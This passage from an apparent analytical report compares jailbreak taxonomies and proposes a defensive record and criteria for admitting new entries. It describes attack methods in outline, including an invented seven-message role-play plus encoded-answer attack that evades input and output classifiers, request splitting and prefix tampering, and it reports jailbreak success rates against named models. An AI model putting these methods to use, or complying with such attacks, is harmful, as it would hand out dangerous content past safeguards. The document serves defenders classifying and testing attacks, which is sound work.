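MLCommons wants to keep the meaning of existing classes fixed and add new kinds of attack as new leaves. Old labels would then remain valid, and readers could compare results for the same class over time. The October benchmark used the February taxonomy unchanged.

Stable classes don't make the scores comparable, though. MLCommons measures by how many percentage points a model's rate of safe answers falls under attack. The average fall was 19.8 points in the first benchmark and 7.57 in the October benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and automated judges had all changed. Among the three smaller models in that benchmark, the fall was about 21 points, close to the earlier figure.

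The first benchmark predates the taxonomy, so this isn't a fair test of whether the taxonomy helps. The next release won't be a fair test either, because MLCommons plans to change the judges, the source of the prompts and the range of attacks again. MLCommons could make the comparison fairer by running some of the same models on both versions and reporting the results for each leaf of the taxonomy.

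The October benchmark's coverage is also incomplete. Each of its twelve attacks belongs to one leaf, so at least five of the seventeen leaves went untested. Maple and colleagues then dropped the attack for content framing and deception because of a problem with the judges, so that category has no result. The published agreement figure of 0.88 among human reviewers is for whether answers were unsafe, so it doesn't show that people would put the same attack in the same leaf.

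MLCommons promises to review the taxonomy periodically and invites outsiders to propose new jailbreak techniques for its benchmarks. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA contributed to the taxonomy, but its only demonstrated use so far is in MLCommons's own benchmark.

### The five side by side

| Catalogue | Purpose | Sorts by | Entries for jailbreaks | How entries get in | Revision | Demonstrated use |
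|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (March 2025) | Common language for standards | System, stage, and attacker's goals, access and knowledge | 1, shared by at least 11 types | Authors' review and public comments | Editions in 2024 and 2025 | Citations in other work |
| MITRE ATLAS (monthly releases) | Describing attacks on AI systems | Attacker's goal, then technique | 1 named for jailbreaks at the end of 2025 | Proposals to MITRE | Monthly | Investigations, threat modelling, vendors' coverage maps |
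| OWASP lists (August 2026; agents, December 2025) | Raising awareness of leading risks | Type of risk | 1, shared with prompt injection | Volunteers choose | Every year or two | Mainly as a checklist |
| CWE (version 5.0, October 2026) | Naming flaws to repair | Type of flaw | 1 close match, CWE-1427 | Proposals to MITRE | Several releases in most years | Labelling of software vulnerabilities |
| MLCommons (February 2026) | Choosing attacks for a benchmark | How a single prompt changes | 17 | Literature search, plus a rule for prominent attacks | "Periodic" review promised | Its own benchmark |

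### Adopt, extend or start anew

Adopting an existing catalogue takes the least work and is often the right choice. A company that wants to log jailbreaks alongside other attacks on its AI systems can use ATLAS today, and its analysts will probably already know the format from ATT&CK. Someone testing chatbots with single prompts should use the MLCommons taxonomy, since a new set of classes would only make the results harder to compare. Neither would be enough for a filter engineer, because Alder's attack would have been in the same ATLAS class as every other jailbreak and would not have fit any class in the MLCommons taxonomy.

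Extending ATLAS is more attractive. ATLAS already has sub-techniques, monthly releases and a process for proposing additions, so a dozen new sub-techniques under "LLM Jailbreak" could reach existing users quickly. Those users wouldn't have to learn another scheme, and MITRE would maintain the entries. But MITRE would also decide which entries to accept, and they would have to follow ATLAS's attacker viewpoint, which suits a red team better than a filter engineer.

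The MLCommons taxonomy would be harder to extend. Its root definition refers to a single prompt, so adding long conversations, multiple accounts or retraining would mean changing the principle behind every class. MLCommons plans to go beyond single-turn attacks, but it hasn't yet shown how other attacks would fit into the tree.

Building a new catalogue lets the builder take the defender's viewpoint and cover every attack within scope, but it also adds another scheme that nobody uses at first. A crosswalk, a table that links each class to its nearest equivalents in other catalogues, reduces this drawback. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a research taxonomy of jailbreaks, already includes explicit cross-references to earlier classifications.

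A crosswalk should record how closely two entries match, since a bare link suggests they are the same. For four attacks, part of one might read:

| Attack | NIST | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Request split up within one message | NISTAML.018 (much broader) | Fragment assembly (close) |
| Request split over a conversation | NISTAML.018 (much broader) | No entry |
| Retraining that removes refusals | Named but not numbered | No entry |
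| Use of somebody else's account | No entry | No entry |

Many categories won't match as neatly. NIST groups swapping letters for symbols with simple ciphers, while MLCommons counts symbol swaps as Perturbation and ciphers presumably belong under its Encoding Abuse category. A record that gives only NIST's group can't be converted to an MLCommons category automatically, so someone has to look at the original attack. ATLAS's monthly releases add to the work, so each link between categories should state the version it refers to.

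For a shared taxonomy meant for defence, the best of the three options is to start a new one with a crosswalk to existing catalogues, provided the new part stays small. The builder should reuse MLCommons's lowest-level categories, including their names, for the single-prompt methods they cover, and use CWE numbers for ordinary software flaws. New classes are needed only for what these leave out, such as attacks spread over several messages or accounts, and for the information a safeguard needs to detect an attack.

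The builder should also propose the jailbreak methods to MITRE as sub-techniques. If MITRE accepts them at a useful level of detail, the new scheme can replace its own list of methods with references to ATLAS.

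## Choosing what to sort attacks by

Researchers and security companies have sorted attacks by the method used, the shortcoming in training that lets the method work, the safeguard it gets past, and the access the attacker needs. Each of these describes a different aspect of an attack, and one attack can fall into several categories even when sorted by only one of them.

An invented attack on Alder's chatbot shows the difficulty. A user spends six messages building a story in which the model plays a retired hacker. In the seventh, the user asks the character to explain how he did his last job and to write the explanation in a simple code. The model does so, and the user decodes a usable guide to breaking into a company's network. Alder's input classifier lets every message through because it scores each one separately. Its output classifier lets the answer through because it can't decode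 it.

### The method used

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, sorts attacks by what the attacker does in the prompt. Its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy has three levels. Prompts are the actual text, techniques are patterns that recur across prompts, and tactics are groups of techniques that exploit a similar mechanism. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* gives Obfuscation, Context Manipulation and Token Manipulation as examples of tactics. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) say they drew on real use, red-team exercises, new research and attack patterns they had observed to build the taxonomy.

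In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal. HiddenLayer keeps goals out of its tactics because an analyst can see a prompt but usually has to guess what its author wanted, and the same trick can serve many purposes. The attack on Alder uses at least two of HiddenLayer's techniques, role-playing and output encoding. It may also use a third, Crescendo, if each message pushes a little further than the last. An analyst can record all three, since Parker and colleagues expect prompts to combine techniques.

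HiddenLayer built the taxonomy because people used "prompt injection" to mean too many things, including how the hostile text was delivered, the technique, the attacker's intent and the damage. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, concedes that the first version's list of objectives had a similar problem, since its nine entries mixed intents, impacts, kinds of failure and methods. "Input or output filter evasion", for example, is usually a means to a goal, and a jailbreak may only be the step that makes some other harm possible.

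In June 2026 the company replaced that list with three broad impacts, on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and put specific objectives under each. The attack on Alder would fall under integrity as a content policy violation, with a subtype for help with offensive hacking. HiddenLayer had set out to separate these things and still mixed them. This is easy to do in a flat list, because nobody has to say what kind of thing an entry is before adding it.

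Some companies would sort attacks by impact first. Palo Alto Networks argues in *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* that most practitioners should care more about what an attack leads to, because techniques keep changing. The company maps more than 30 techniques to their impacts. Sorting by impact may suit a manager deciding what to worry about, but it has the same drawback as CWE-200. One technique can lead to several impacts, as Palo Alto Networks acknowledges, so a filter engineer can't tell from the impact what to build.

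A method label helps a defender choose which variants to test and what kinds of example to add to a classifier's training, but it is a poor guide to how well the next attack in the class will work. Hong, Wu and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models for *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 272 studies. (The survey of multi-turn jailbreaks with the same title is a different paper.) On hosted models with added defences, attacks that disguise the wording of a request led other kinds by 2.3 percentage points. When a single attack, CodeChameleon, was left out, they trailed by 1.7 points.

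Even a single named attack can vary widely in how often it succeeds. ABJAttack uses a second language model to help write its prompts. When Hong and colleagues changed only that second model, the attack's success rate against one target model rose from 27% to 61%.

### The cause in training

NIST's two explanations for why jailbreaks work also appear in *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. It uses "competing objectives" for a conflict with the training to refuse and "mismatched generalization" for a gap in that training. It supports both hypotheses with simple attacks designed to exploit them.

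Peláez-González and colleagues develop this into a full classification in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, first a preprint in 2025 and then a journal article in April 2026. They started from theory. They picture everything the model read in its first stage of training as one large region, with the examples of helpful and harmful answers from its safety training as two smaller, overlapping regions inside it. An attack can then aim at three places:

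- the part of the large region that safety training never reached (mismatched generalization);
- the overlap, where an answer is both helpful and harmful (competing objectives);
- thinly covered parts of the harmful region, where a small change in wording can tip the model into answering (weak robustness).

They sorted published attacks into these three classes and ran no experiments of their own.

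The role in the attack on Alder exploits competing objectives, and the code probably exploits mismatched generalization. The attack therefore goes into the paper's fourth class, "mixed", and spreading the story over seven messages doesn't affect the label. The paper's table of ten mixed attacks on text models has ticks showing which of the three shortcomings each one exploits, and those ticks would be just as useful without the class name.

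Knowing why an attack works helps a defender because gaps in safety training and conflicting objectives need different repairs. Peláez-González and colleagues also separate attacks on the prompt from attacks that tamper with the answer as the model produces it, for example by writing its opening words. Screening prompts does little to stop tampering, but a company that hosts its own model can prevent users from doing it.

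But causes are hard to check, and two papers can give different ones for the same attack. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, also classifies attacks by the weakness they exploit and, like Peláez-González and colleagues' paper, has a class for gaps in safety training. Both papers cover ReNeLLM, an automated attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside a harmless-looking task. Zhou and colleagues put ReNeLLM in the safety-training class because it translates part of the request from English into Chinese. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute it to competing objectives and weak robustness. Either explanation could be right, and neither paper reports an experiment that would settle the question.

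### The safeguard defeated

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) sort attacks by which safeguard failed, which is what a filter engineer would most like to know. They divide safeguards by whether they check the request or the answer, and by whether they look for harmful wording or harmful intent, which gives four "checkpoints". They based this division on earlier evidence that commercial chatbots filter both requests and answers.

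They then designed 13 ways of disguising a request, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. Including tests of the undisguised requests, they ran 3,312 tests on three models. They scored each answer 0 for a full refusal, one-third for a partial leak, two-thirds for most of the information, and 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

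| Checkpoint the attack aims at | What the checkpoint looks for | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undisguised request) | – | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input, literal | Harmful words in the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input, intent | A harmful purpose behind the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output, literal | Harmful words in the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output, intent | An answer that could enable harm, however it is worded | 82% | 80% | 78% |

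All three models have since been superseded, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. Giving a request a respectable purpose helped a great deal, while disguising its words hardly helped. Swapping letters for symbols worked less well than asking plainly, apparently because the models detected the substitution.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju point out that every prompt aimed at an output checkpoint also gave the request a respectable purpose, so much of its success may come from getting past the input checkpoint. They could see only the final answers, and they treat their four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a description of how the models are built. A high score for output-literal attacks might therefore mean that a filter missed the answer or that the company had no such filter. Scores within a class could also vary widely. Against Claude,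 the three techniques aimed at the output-literal checkpoint scored 24%, 54% and 74%.

The framework covers only single prompts, so the attack on Alder is strictly outside it. If we set that limit aside, the story targets the input-intent checkpoint and the code targets the output-literal one. Judging by their tests, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju would classify the attack as output-literal, and anyone reading that label would not know that the attack also used a story.

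Unlike an outside tester, Alder can see from its logs that the request got past the refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier, and it can record all three. For a developer, the most useful way to sort attacks is by which safeguards they got past, but only if the developer records what each safeguard did instead of inferring it from the prompt.

### The attacker's access and costs

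Hong and colleagues first divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model. A "black-box" attacker can only send requests and read answers, as an ordinary customer does. A "white-box" attacker has the model's weights and can retrain it, edit it or use its internal calculations to search for a prompt that works. They then split black-box attacks into five groups, including changes to the prompt, automated search and multi-turn attacks, and white-box attacks into two. The team grouped papers with help from a language model, then reviewed them by hand and refined the categories over several rounds.

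The attack on Alder is clearly black-box, but within that category it fits several groups, because the user spread it over several turns, hid its purpose in a story and exploited the model's tendency to go along with role-play. Hong and colleagues allow for this by giving an attack every label that applies. But their first division, by whether the attacker has the model's weights, still separates attacks that belong together. Automated search for a working prompt appears in both halves. They also list multi-turn attacks separately from changes to the prompt, although an attacker can spread almost any changed prompt over several turns.

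The attacker's access to the model determines which remedies can work. A company can limit how many requests an account sends, but it can't limit someone running a downloaded model at home. The number of queries an attack needs matters for the same reason. On hosted models, attacks averaged 1.0 logged queries per request without a helper model and 3.7 with one. White-box searches on downloaded models averaged 59.3. Some of these counts may include calls to models other than the target. A limit that stops a long search would not stop the user of Alder's chatbot, who needed seven messages.

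An attack labeled white-box may still work on hosted models, because an attacker can find a working prompt on a downloaded model and then try it on a hosted one. Zhou and colleagues therefore list the AutoDAN attack twice, once for the version that needs the weights and once for the version that transfers.

Access also doesn't indicate how safe a model is. Hong and colleagues tested the same black-box attacks on hosted and downloadable models. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones at almost the same rate, 20.4% for hosted models and 21.2% for downloadable ones. They turned harmful answers into harmless ones far more often on downloadable models (20.3% of requests) than on hosted models (4.2%). One small model, Ministral-8B, answered 55.2% of harmful requests when asked directly but an average of only 24.8% under attack. Some rewritten requests had become too hard for it to follow.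 A developer who saw a low success rate for encoded requests could easily mistake this inability for a working safeguard, but a more capable model might understand the requests.

### Two sets of labels for each attack

Zhou and colleagues keep the reason an attack works separate from how someone carries it out. They collected 43 methods from 36 papers, and all three labelled each method independently before settling their disagreements. Their first set of labels has four weaknesses:

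- **Out-of-distribution input:** safety training seldom covered this kind of text.
- **Implicit patterns:** the model has learned human habits, such as yielding to persuasion.
- **Attention dilution:** long or distracting text draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.
- **Prefix dependency:** the model tends to carry on in the way an answer has begun.

The second set of criteria covers whether the attacker sends one request, several in turn, or many at once, and whether the text reads naturally. It also covers which models the attack depends on or targets, and whether a language model helps write prompts or judge answers.

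In the attack on Alder, the code is out-of-distribution input, the role exploits an implicit pattern, and the long story may dilute attention. The user sent several natural-sounding requests, one after another, to a closed model, without help from another model. Together, these details describe the attack much better than any single class could.

Separate labels also let researchers look for connections between them. Zhou and colleagues checked 99 pairs of labels, using a scale on which 1 means that two labels always occur together and −1 means that they never do. White-box attacks on the start of an answer tended not to target closed models (−0.53), which is unsurprising because closed models don't provide the access these attacks need. These attacks also tended to use nonsensical text (0.57), so a filter for such text might catch many of them while doing little against the one on Alder.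 The sample is small and many of the methods build on one another, so Zhou and colleagues rightly treat these numbers as tendencies in the current research.

### Why a single tree forces an arbitrary choice

A tree gives each attack only one place. If the tree divides first by method, somebody has to decide whether the attack on Alder is role-play or encoding. Dividing first by cause or by safeguard raises the same problem, because the attack exploits at least two causes and gets past three safeguards. Dividing first by access avoids the problem at that level, but it returns at the next one.

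The usual rule is to sort an attack by its dominant method, as MLCommons does, but which method dominates depends on the target. Two companies could therefore apply the rule correctly and file the same attack in different places. The user wouldn't have needed the code against a chatbot with no output classifier, or the story against a model that would answer almost anything in code. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the most successful of the 16 black-box attacks against GPT-5.2 was GPTFUZZER, an automated search. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it was CodeChameleon, which conceals a request by encoding it, and against Gemini 3 Flash it was DRA, which relies partly on breaking a request up.

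Choosing one class can also distort the totals. Zhou and colleagues gave 31 of their 43 methods more than one weakness, but they also grouped the methods by primary weakness, so it is possible to compare the two counts:

| Weakness | Methods with it as the primary weakness | Methods that exploit it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | 9 | 9 |
| Implicit patterns | 20 | 34 |
| Attention dilution | 5 | 28 |
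| Prefix dependency | 9 | 14 |

The second column shows that nearly two-thirds of the methods use attention dilution, but a developer who saw only the first column would probably leave it until last.

A tree is still better for some jobs. People can learn it quickly, the counts for its branches add up to the number of attacks, and a benchmark author can take one attack from each branch. But anyone who has recorded several answers for each attack can build a tree from them by choosing which question comes first, whereas someone who has only the tree can't recover the answers it leaves out.

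Some practitioners have already moved towards classifying attacks by several separate questions. The Arcanum taxonomy, written for people who test systems by attacking them, has separate categories for what the attacker wants, how they manipulate the model, how they get past filters and where the text enters the system. In Alder's attack, the role would presumably count as manipulation and the code as a way past filters, so the attack could have both labels. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* reports that the latest version grew from 107 entries to 172. The security company CrowdStrike also warns that one incident can combine several techniques, and that "prompt injection" alone doesn't explain it.

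### Whether a record is too much work

One obvious objection to a record is that it takes longer to fill in. A tester who finds a new jailbreak wants to report it and collect the bounty, and a triage team with forty reports to sort won't want to answer six questions about each. Much of the information may also be missing. Trusted Introducer's doubts about whether finer sorting is worth the effort apply here too.

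This is a good reason to keep the record short, but one person doesn't have to fill in all of it. The tester knows what they typed and where. Software can record the number of messages and the type of account, and an engineer can add what each safeguard did once someone has looked at the logs. The triage team may need only the first answer, and a record with only the method filled in is no worse than a label from a tree. People should also be able to answer "unknown".

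Counting is the more serious difficulty. The second column of the table above adds up to 85, although there are only 43 methods, and a careless reader could mistake that total for the number of attacks. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Even if each attack uses just one method, twenty methods, three ways of spreading an attack and five places where its text can arrive make 300 combinations. A company with a hundred reports a year would have none for most of these.

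Analysts can report results without counting every combination. They can give the share of attacks that used each method, such as role-play, state that the shares overlap, and compare the answers to two questions at a time when there is a reason to. If a regulator needs totals that add up, it can publish a rule for choosing one method per attack and apply it to the finished records. Another regulator could apply a different rule to the same records. With a tree, each analyst makes that choice while classifying the attack and may not record why.

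Analysts may also be tempted to tick every method that might apply. Records full of speculative labels would be worse than a tree, because every method would seem to appear in every attack. A simple remedy is to list a method only if the analyst can point to it in the text or the logs. This is close to HiddenLayer's distinction between what an analyst observes and what they infer.

### A minimal record

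Six questions seem to be enough for a taxonomy meant for defence. The table gives the answers for the role-play attack and for the earlier attack on Alder that delivered the pieces of a split request in uploaded documents.

| Question | Possible answers | Role-play attack | Split request in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which methods did the attacker use? | One or more from a shared list | Role-play; encoded answer | Splitting a request |
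| How far did the attacker spread the request? | One message; one conversation; several conversations or accounts | One conversation | One conversation |
| Where did the attacker's text arrive? | Typed; uploaded; both; retraining examples; no hostile text | Typed | Uploaded |
| What did each safeguard do? | For each one: stopped it; missed it; switched off; unknown | Refusal training and both classifiers missed it; monitoring unknown | Refusal training and input classifier missed it; others unknown |
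| What access did the attack need, and how many attempts? | Ordinary account; account with extra permissions; ability to retrain; copy of the weights | Ordinary account; one attempt | Ordinary account; attempts unknown |
| What flaw let it work? | One or more listed flaws; known but not listed; unknown | Input classifier scores each message by itself; output classifier can't read codes; reason the model complied unknown | Input classifier doesn't read the whole conversation, including documents |

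A different answer to any of these questions would change what a defender does. For example, if the text arrived in a document, retraining a classifier on typed messages won't be enough. The two attacks exploit the same flaw, and repairing it might have stopped both, but labels based on method would not have shown the connection.

The second question is how far the attacker spread the request. The filter engineer originally worded it as how much a safeguard must examine, but that wording has two answers for the role-play attack. An input classifier would need to read the whole conversation, but an output classifier that could decode the model's answer might need only the last message. The new wording has one answer, and the engineer can then work out how much each safeguard must examine.

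The first question allows several answers, so under Nickerson and colleagues' rules it counts as a set of yes-or-no dimensions. The person filling in the record still sees one question, so this shouldn't make the scheme harder to use.

The record leaves out the attacker's motive, because analysts can seldom observe it and it rarely changes the fix. It also leaves out how dangerous the answer was. The date, the model's version, the subject of the request and any assumptions about the attacker's skill and money belong in the incident report that the record is attached to.

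## Setting the level of detail and admitting new entries

The first question in that record is which methods the attacker used, and the answers come from a shared list. Someone has to decide what goes on the list and how finely to divide it. If it has too few entries, Alder's engineer would again find every jailbreak under one label. If it has too many, two analysts could file the same attack under similar entries and never see each other's reports.

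### One attack with 29 names

Researchers have already produced far more names than anyone could use. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, took 932 papers on attacks against language models, published between 2023 and early 2026, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the specific attacks in each. They left out attacks on a model's training. The count shrank in stages:

- Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks.
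- Merging different spellings and known aliases left 2,521 attacks.
- The team dropped 161 of these, mostly because they weren't attacks or were out of scope. The rest went into 401 classes of a taxonomy the team had designed, with Gemini doing most of the sorting.

GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN appeared under 11. Many of the 29 are probably trivial variations, such as the abbreviation and the full name, but a simple search of a company's records would still miss some of them.

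It is harder to say how often people rediscover an old method and rename it. Iyer and colleagues say this happens often, but they found few definite cases. They reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty and corrected 33, but only five of those were rediscoveries that didn't credit the earlier work. Most of the others were generic labels or duplicates from a single paper. Five is a minimum because the check worked only when papers visibly contradicted each other, so it would have missed the tester's rediscovery at Alder.

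The 401 classes aren't a count of distinct methods either. Sixty of them hold ten or more attacks each, and the largest, for manipulated images, holds 126.

The automated reading also misses some attacks. When an expert checked 13 papers by hand, Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks they described. All nine it missed were lesser-known, the kind cataloguers most need help finding. The collection of papers is also incomplete. Another survey cited 26 attack papers that should have qualified, but the collection included only 8 of them. The taxonomy already had classes for the attacks in the other 18.

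Two experts also classified 115 of the attacks separately and chose the same narrow class for 70.4% of them. In 29 of their 34 disagreements, one expert accepted Gemini's class while the other wanted a more specific one in the same branch. Most of their disagreements were therefore about how precisely to name the attack, so a shared list needs a rule for the level of detail as well as good definitions.

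### Twenty methods make 1,330 combinations

Attackers often combine methods, but a catalogue that lists the combinations soon becomes too long to use. Twenty methods give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A twenty-first method would add 20 pairs and 190 triples, most of which nobody would have tried.

The catalogue should therefore list only the components. A combination belongs in a case, which is a filled-in record that names its components, like the one for the role-play attack on Alder.

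A short list of components can produce many attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a pool of 67 components: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 optional additions, 17 ways of transforming the content and 6 follow-up messages. An attacker can include or omit each addition, so the additions alone allow more than two million selections. The whole pool gives over 100 million valid attacks.

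The team ran 1,500 of these against each of four models in July 2026. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
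|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Giving each universal jailbreak its own entry would have added 448 entries to the catalogue for Grok alone, all built from the same 67 parts, and taught defenders little. The expert's attacks did best in the same fields where random attacks did best against Grok and Gemini (a correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than uncovering new kinds. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence.

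Timm and colleagues also discount near-duplicates when they estimate what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any component that every attack uses. Suppose ten equally good jailbreaks share three components and each adds a different fourth. Any two of them have three components in common out of five, an overlap of 0.6. The effective number of jailbreaks is then

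10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6,

where 10 counts each jailbreak's complete overlap with itself and 90 is the number of ordered pairs. Ten completely different jailbreaks would count as ten. Anyone reporting how many new jailbreaks a test found could usefully give both numbers. The discount depends only on ingredients, however, so it can't show whether a filter would treat two jailbreaks alike.

A few combinations of techniques may need a fix that neither technique needs alone. If an attacker encodes a request and then splits the encoded text across several messages, a filter may have to join the pieces before decoding them. A note in both entries is probably enough. A combination should get its own entry only if defenders have to build something that the notes can't cover.

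### Add, place or merge

As in ATT&CK, the curators can add a proposed attack as a new entry, place it under an existing entry, or merge it into an existing entry. ATT&CK's curators weigh six factors, but curators of a taxonomy meant for defence should decide most cases by whether defences respond differently to the new attack than to those already listed.

1. **Take the attack apart.** If it only combines methods already on the list, record it as a case and stop.
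2. **Check the record's other questions.** Splitting a request over typed messages and splitting it over uploaded documents are one method, because the record already asks where the text arrived.
3. **Find the nearest existing entry,** searching aliases as well as names.
4. **Test both attacks on the same safeguards,** using the same harmful requests and safeguards from at least two developers.
5. **Merge if the safeguards respond alike.** The new name becomes an alias, so that people who know only that name can still find the entry.
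6. **Place it under the existing entry if the safeguards respond differently but the same kind of repair would work.**
7. **Add a new entry if it needs a different kind of repair.**

Suppose the list has an entry for requests disguised as fiction, based mostly on thrillers, and people propose three more entries. The figures are invented rates at which the developers' input classifiers catch each attack.

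| Attack | Caught | Repair needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in a thriller | 90% | – | Existing entry |
| Request in a stage play | 88% | Nothing new | Merge |
| Request in a poem | 35% | Training examples in verse | Place under fiction |
| Request in a simple code | 30% | A decoder in front of the classifier | Add |

If Alder's classifier caught 35% of the poems and Birch's caught 89%, poems shouldn't get their own entry yet. The gap would be a flaw in Alder's product, and Alder could record it under the question about what let the attack work.

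Harder cases fall in between, and catch rates can make a gap look smaller than it is. A filter that catches 99% of one variant and 90% of another misses 1% of the first and 10% of the second, a tenfold difference. The curators should compare miss rates too, and ask whether an engineer would do anything about the difference.

A large number of attacks under an entry isn't a good reason to split it. Iyer and colleagues recommend dividing their largest classes, and some of the splits they suggest seem more useful than others. They would separate images containing written text from images with subtle changes to the pixels, which seems useful because software can read the text and pass it to an ordinary filter. They would also divide attacks that another language model refines step by step, according to how the refining works. That distinction may not help a filter that checks only the finished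 prompt.

### How many tests, and how long the answer lasts

Showing that two variants differ usually takes fewer tests than showing that they are alike. If each variant gets *n* tries and the filter catches shares *p₁* and *p₂* of them, the margin of error on the gap, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) ÷ *n*].

A filter might catch 18 of 20 thrillers and 7 of 20 poems. The gap is 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25. The true gap is therefore very likely at least 30 points, which is enough to justify a separate entry.

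With 50 attempts of each kind, a safeguard might catch 45 attacks framed as thrillers and 44 framed as stage plays. The gap is only 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is 12, so the catch rate for stage plays could be as much as 14 points lower. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 300 attempts of each kind. Those attempts also have to differ in more than small details, because 300 copies of one story with the names changed would mostly test that story.

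Timm and colleagues do a similar calculation for an attacker who wants to confirm that a jailbreak works more than 75% of the time. If its true success rate is 85%, the attacker needs 103 tries to have an 80% chance of confirming it. If the true rate is 80%, the same formula gives 441 tries.

Curators who can't make 300 tries should keep a doubtful variant as a named example under the existing entry, along with its results. They can easily split it off later if they record which variant each attack used.

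A result can also go out of date. Drawing on two years of testing safeguards with most of the leading developers, Davies points out in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. FAR.AI's expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, while in the other four fields the number stayed about the same or rose. A comparison of two methods on biology requests could therefore have given a different result on the newer model. Every test result in the catalogue should give its date and the versions of the model and safeguards.

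If Alder then trains its classifier on verse and the classifier catches 89% of poems, the curators should still keep the two entries separate. The gap closed only after somebody treated poems as a separate problem, and the next company to build a classifier may have the same gap. Merging makes sense only if safeguards that had no special training on the variant also catch it about as often as the original.

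### How much evidence an entry needs

In its current instructions to ATT&CK contributors, MITRE asks for evidence that real adversaries have used a technique, and says it will not add behaviour that is hypothetical or "only seen in a lab". The rule may be looser in practice, since MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists published research as a source.

Requiring observed misuse keeps a list short and directs defenders to attacks people really use. This requirement suits ATT&CK because security companies have published reports of intrusions for many years. Even those reports are a biased sample, and MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns that they favour new and interesting techniques.

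The bias would be worse for attacks on AI safeguards. A company may eventually notice that its files have been stolen, but a successful jailbreak can leave no victim who knows about it. The developer holds the logs but may have no reason to check them if its monitoring missed the attack. A catalogue limited to observed misuse would therefore tend to omit the attacks that monitoring misses. For the most dangerous subjects, the first real case could also be a disaster, so waiting for one before adding an entry would be risky.

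Much of what is known comes from testers instead. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, the British and American government institutes that test AI, and academic papers. Most came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, which is better evidence than a laboratory result on an unprotected model. However, none of the three sources is a record of misuse. Strom and colleagues, who designed ATT&CK, write that where there is little intelligence about real attackers, a catalogue built by their method may have to include a lot of behaviour that is theoretical or taken from red teams.

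Another option is to require reproduction by someone outside the original team. This would filter out many weak claims, provided that a person reads the model's answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that repeat a request many times, had people check 500 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. Of the answers from one small model that the automated judge Granite counted as jailbreaks, only 14% were actually harmful. The figure was 79% for another judge, HarmBench, and 88% for answers that both judges flagged. Two teams relying on Granite could therefore easily appear to reproduce an attack that hardly works.

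The second team should start from the written description, not the original prompts. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their components this way because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. A copied prompt may fail only because the developer has seen it before. Working from the description also tests whether the entry explains the method well enough for others to recognise it.

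A reasonable minimum for admitting an attack is that it works on one widely used model with its normal safeguards switched on. It needn't work on the best-defended model available. In FAR.AI's test, no combination of components was a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same components worked well against Grok and Gemini.

The third option is to admit more attacks and label the evidence. In September 2025 MITRE gave the techniques in ATLAS one of three labels:

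- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The split-request attack would have been Feasible in February, when the university published its paper, and Demonstrated in June, when the tester used it on Alder's chatbot. It would become Realized if Alder found somebody misusing it. These labels don't show whether anyone has repeated the result. The tester had never read the paper, so the June report was also an independent reproduction, which the catalogue should record separately.

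People can ignore labels, as many do with CWE's mapping notes. A vendor could claim to cover 200 entries without mentioning that most of those attacks had worked only in a laboratory. A list can also grow quickly without a threshold. Of the 507 classes in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, the team added 106 from reasoning about possible threats or from other security literature, and no paper in its collection mentioned an attack that belonged in them. Such ideas are useful to a red team but shouldn't be in the same list as attacks that work.

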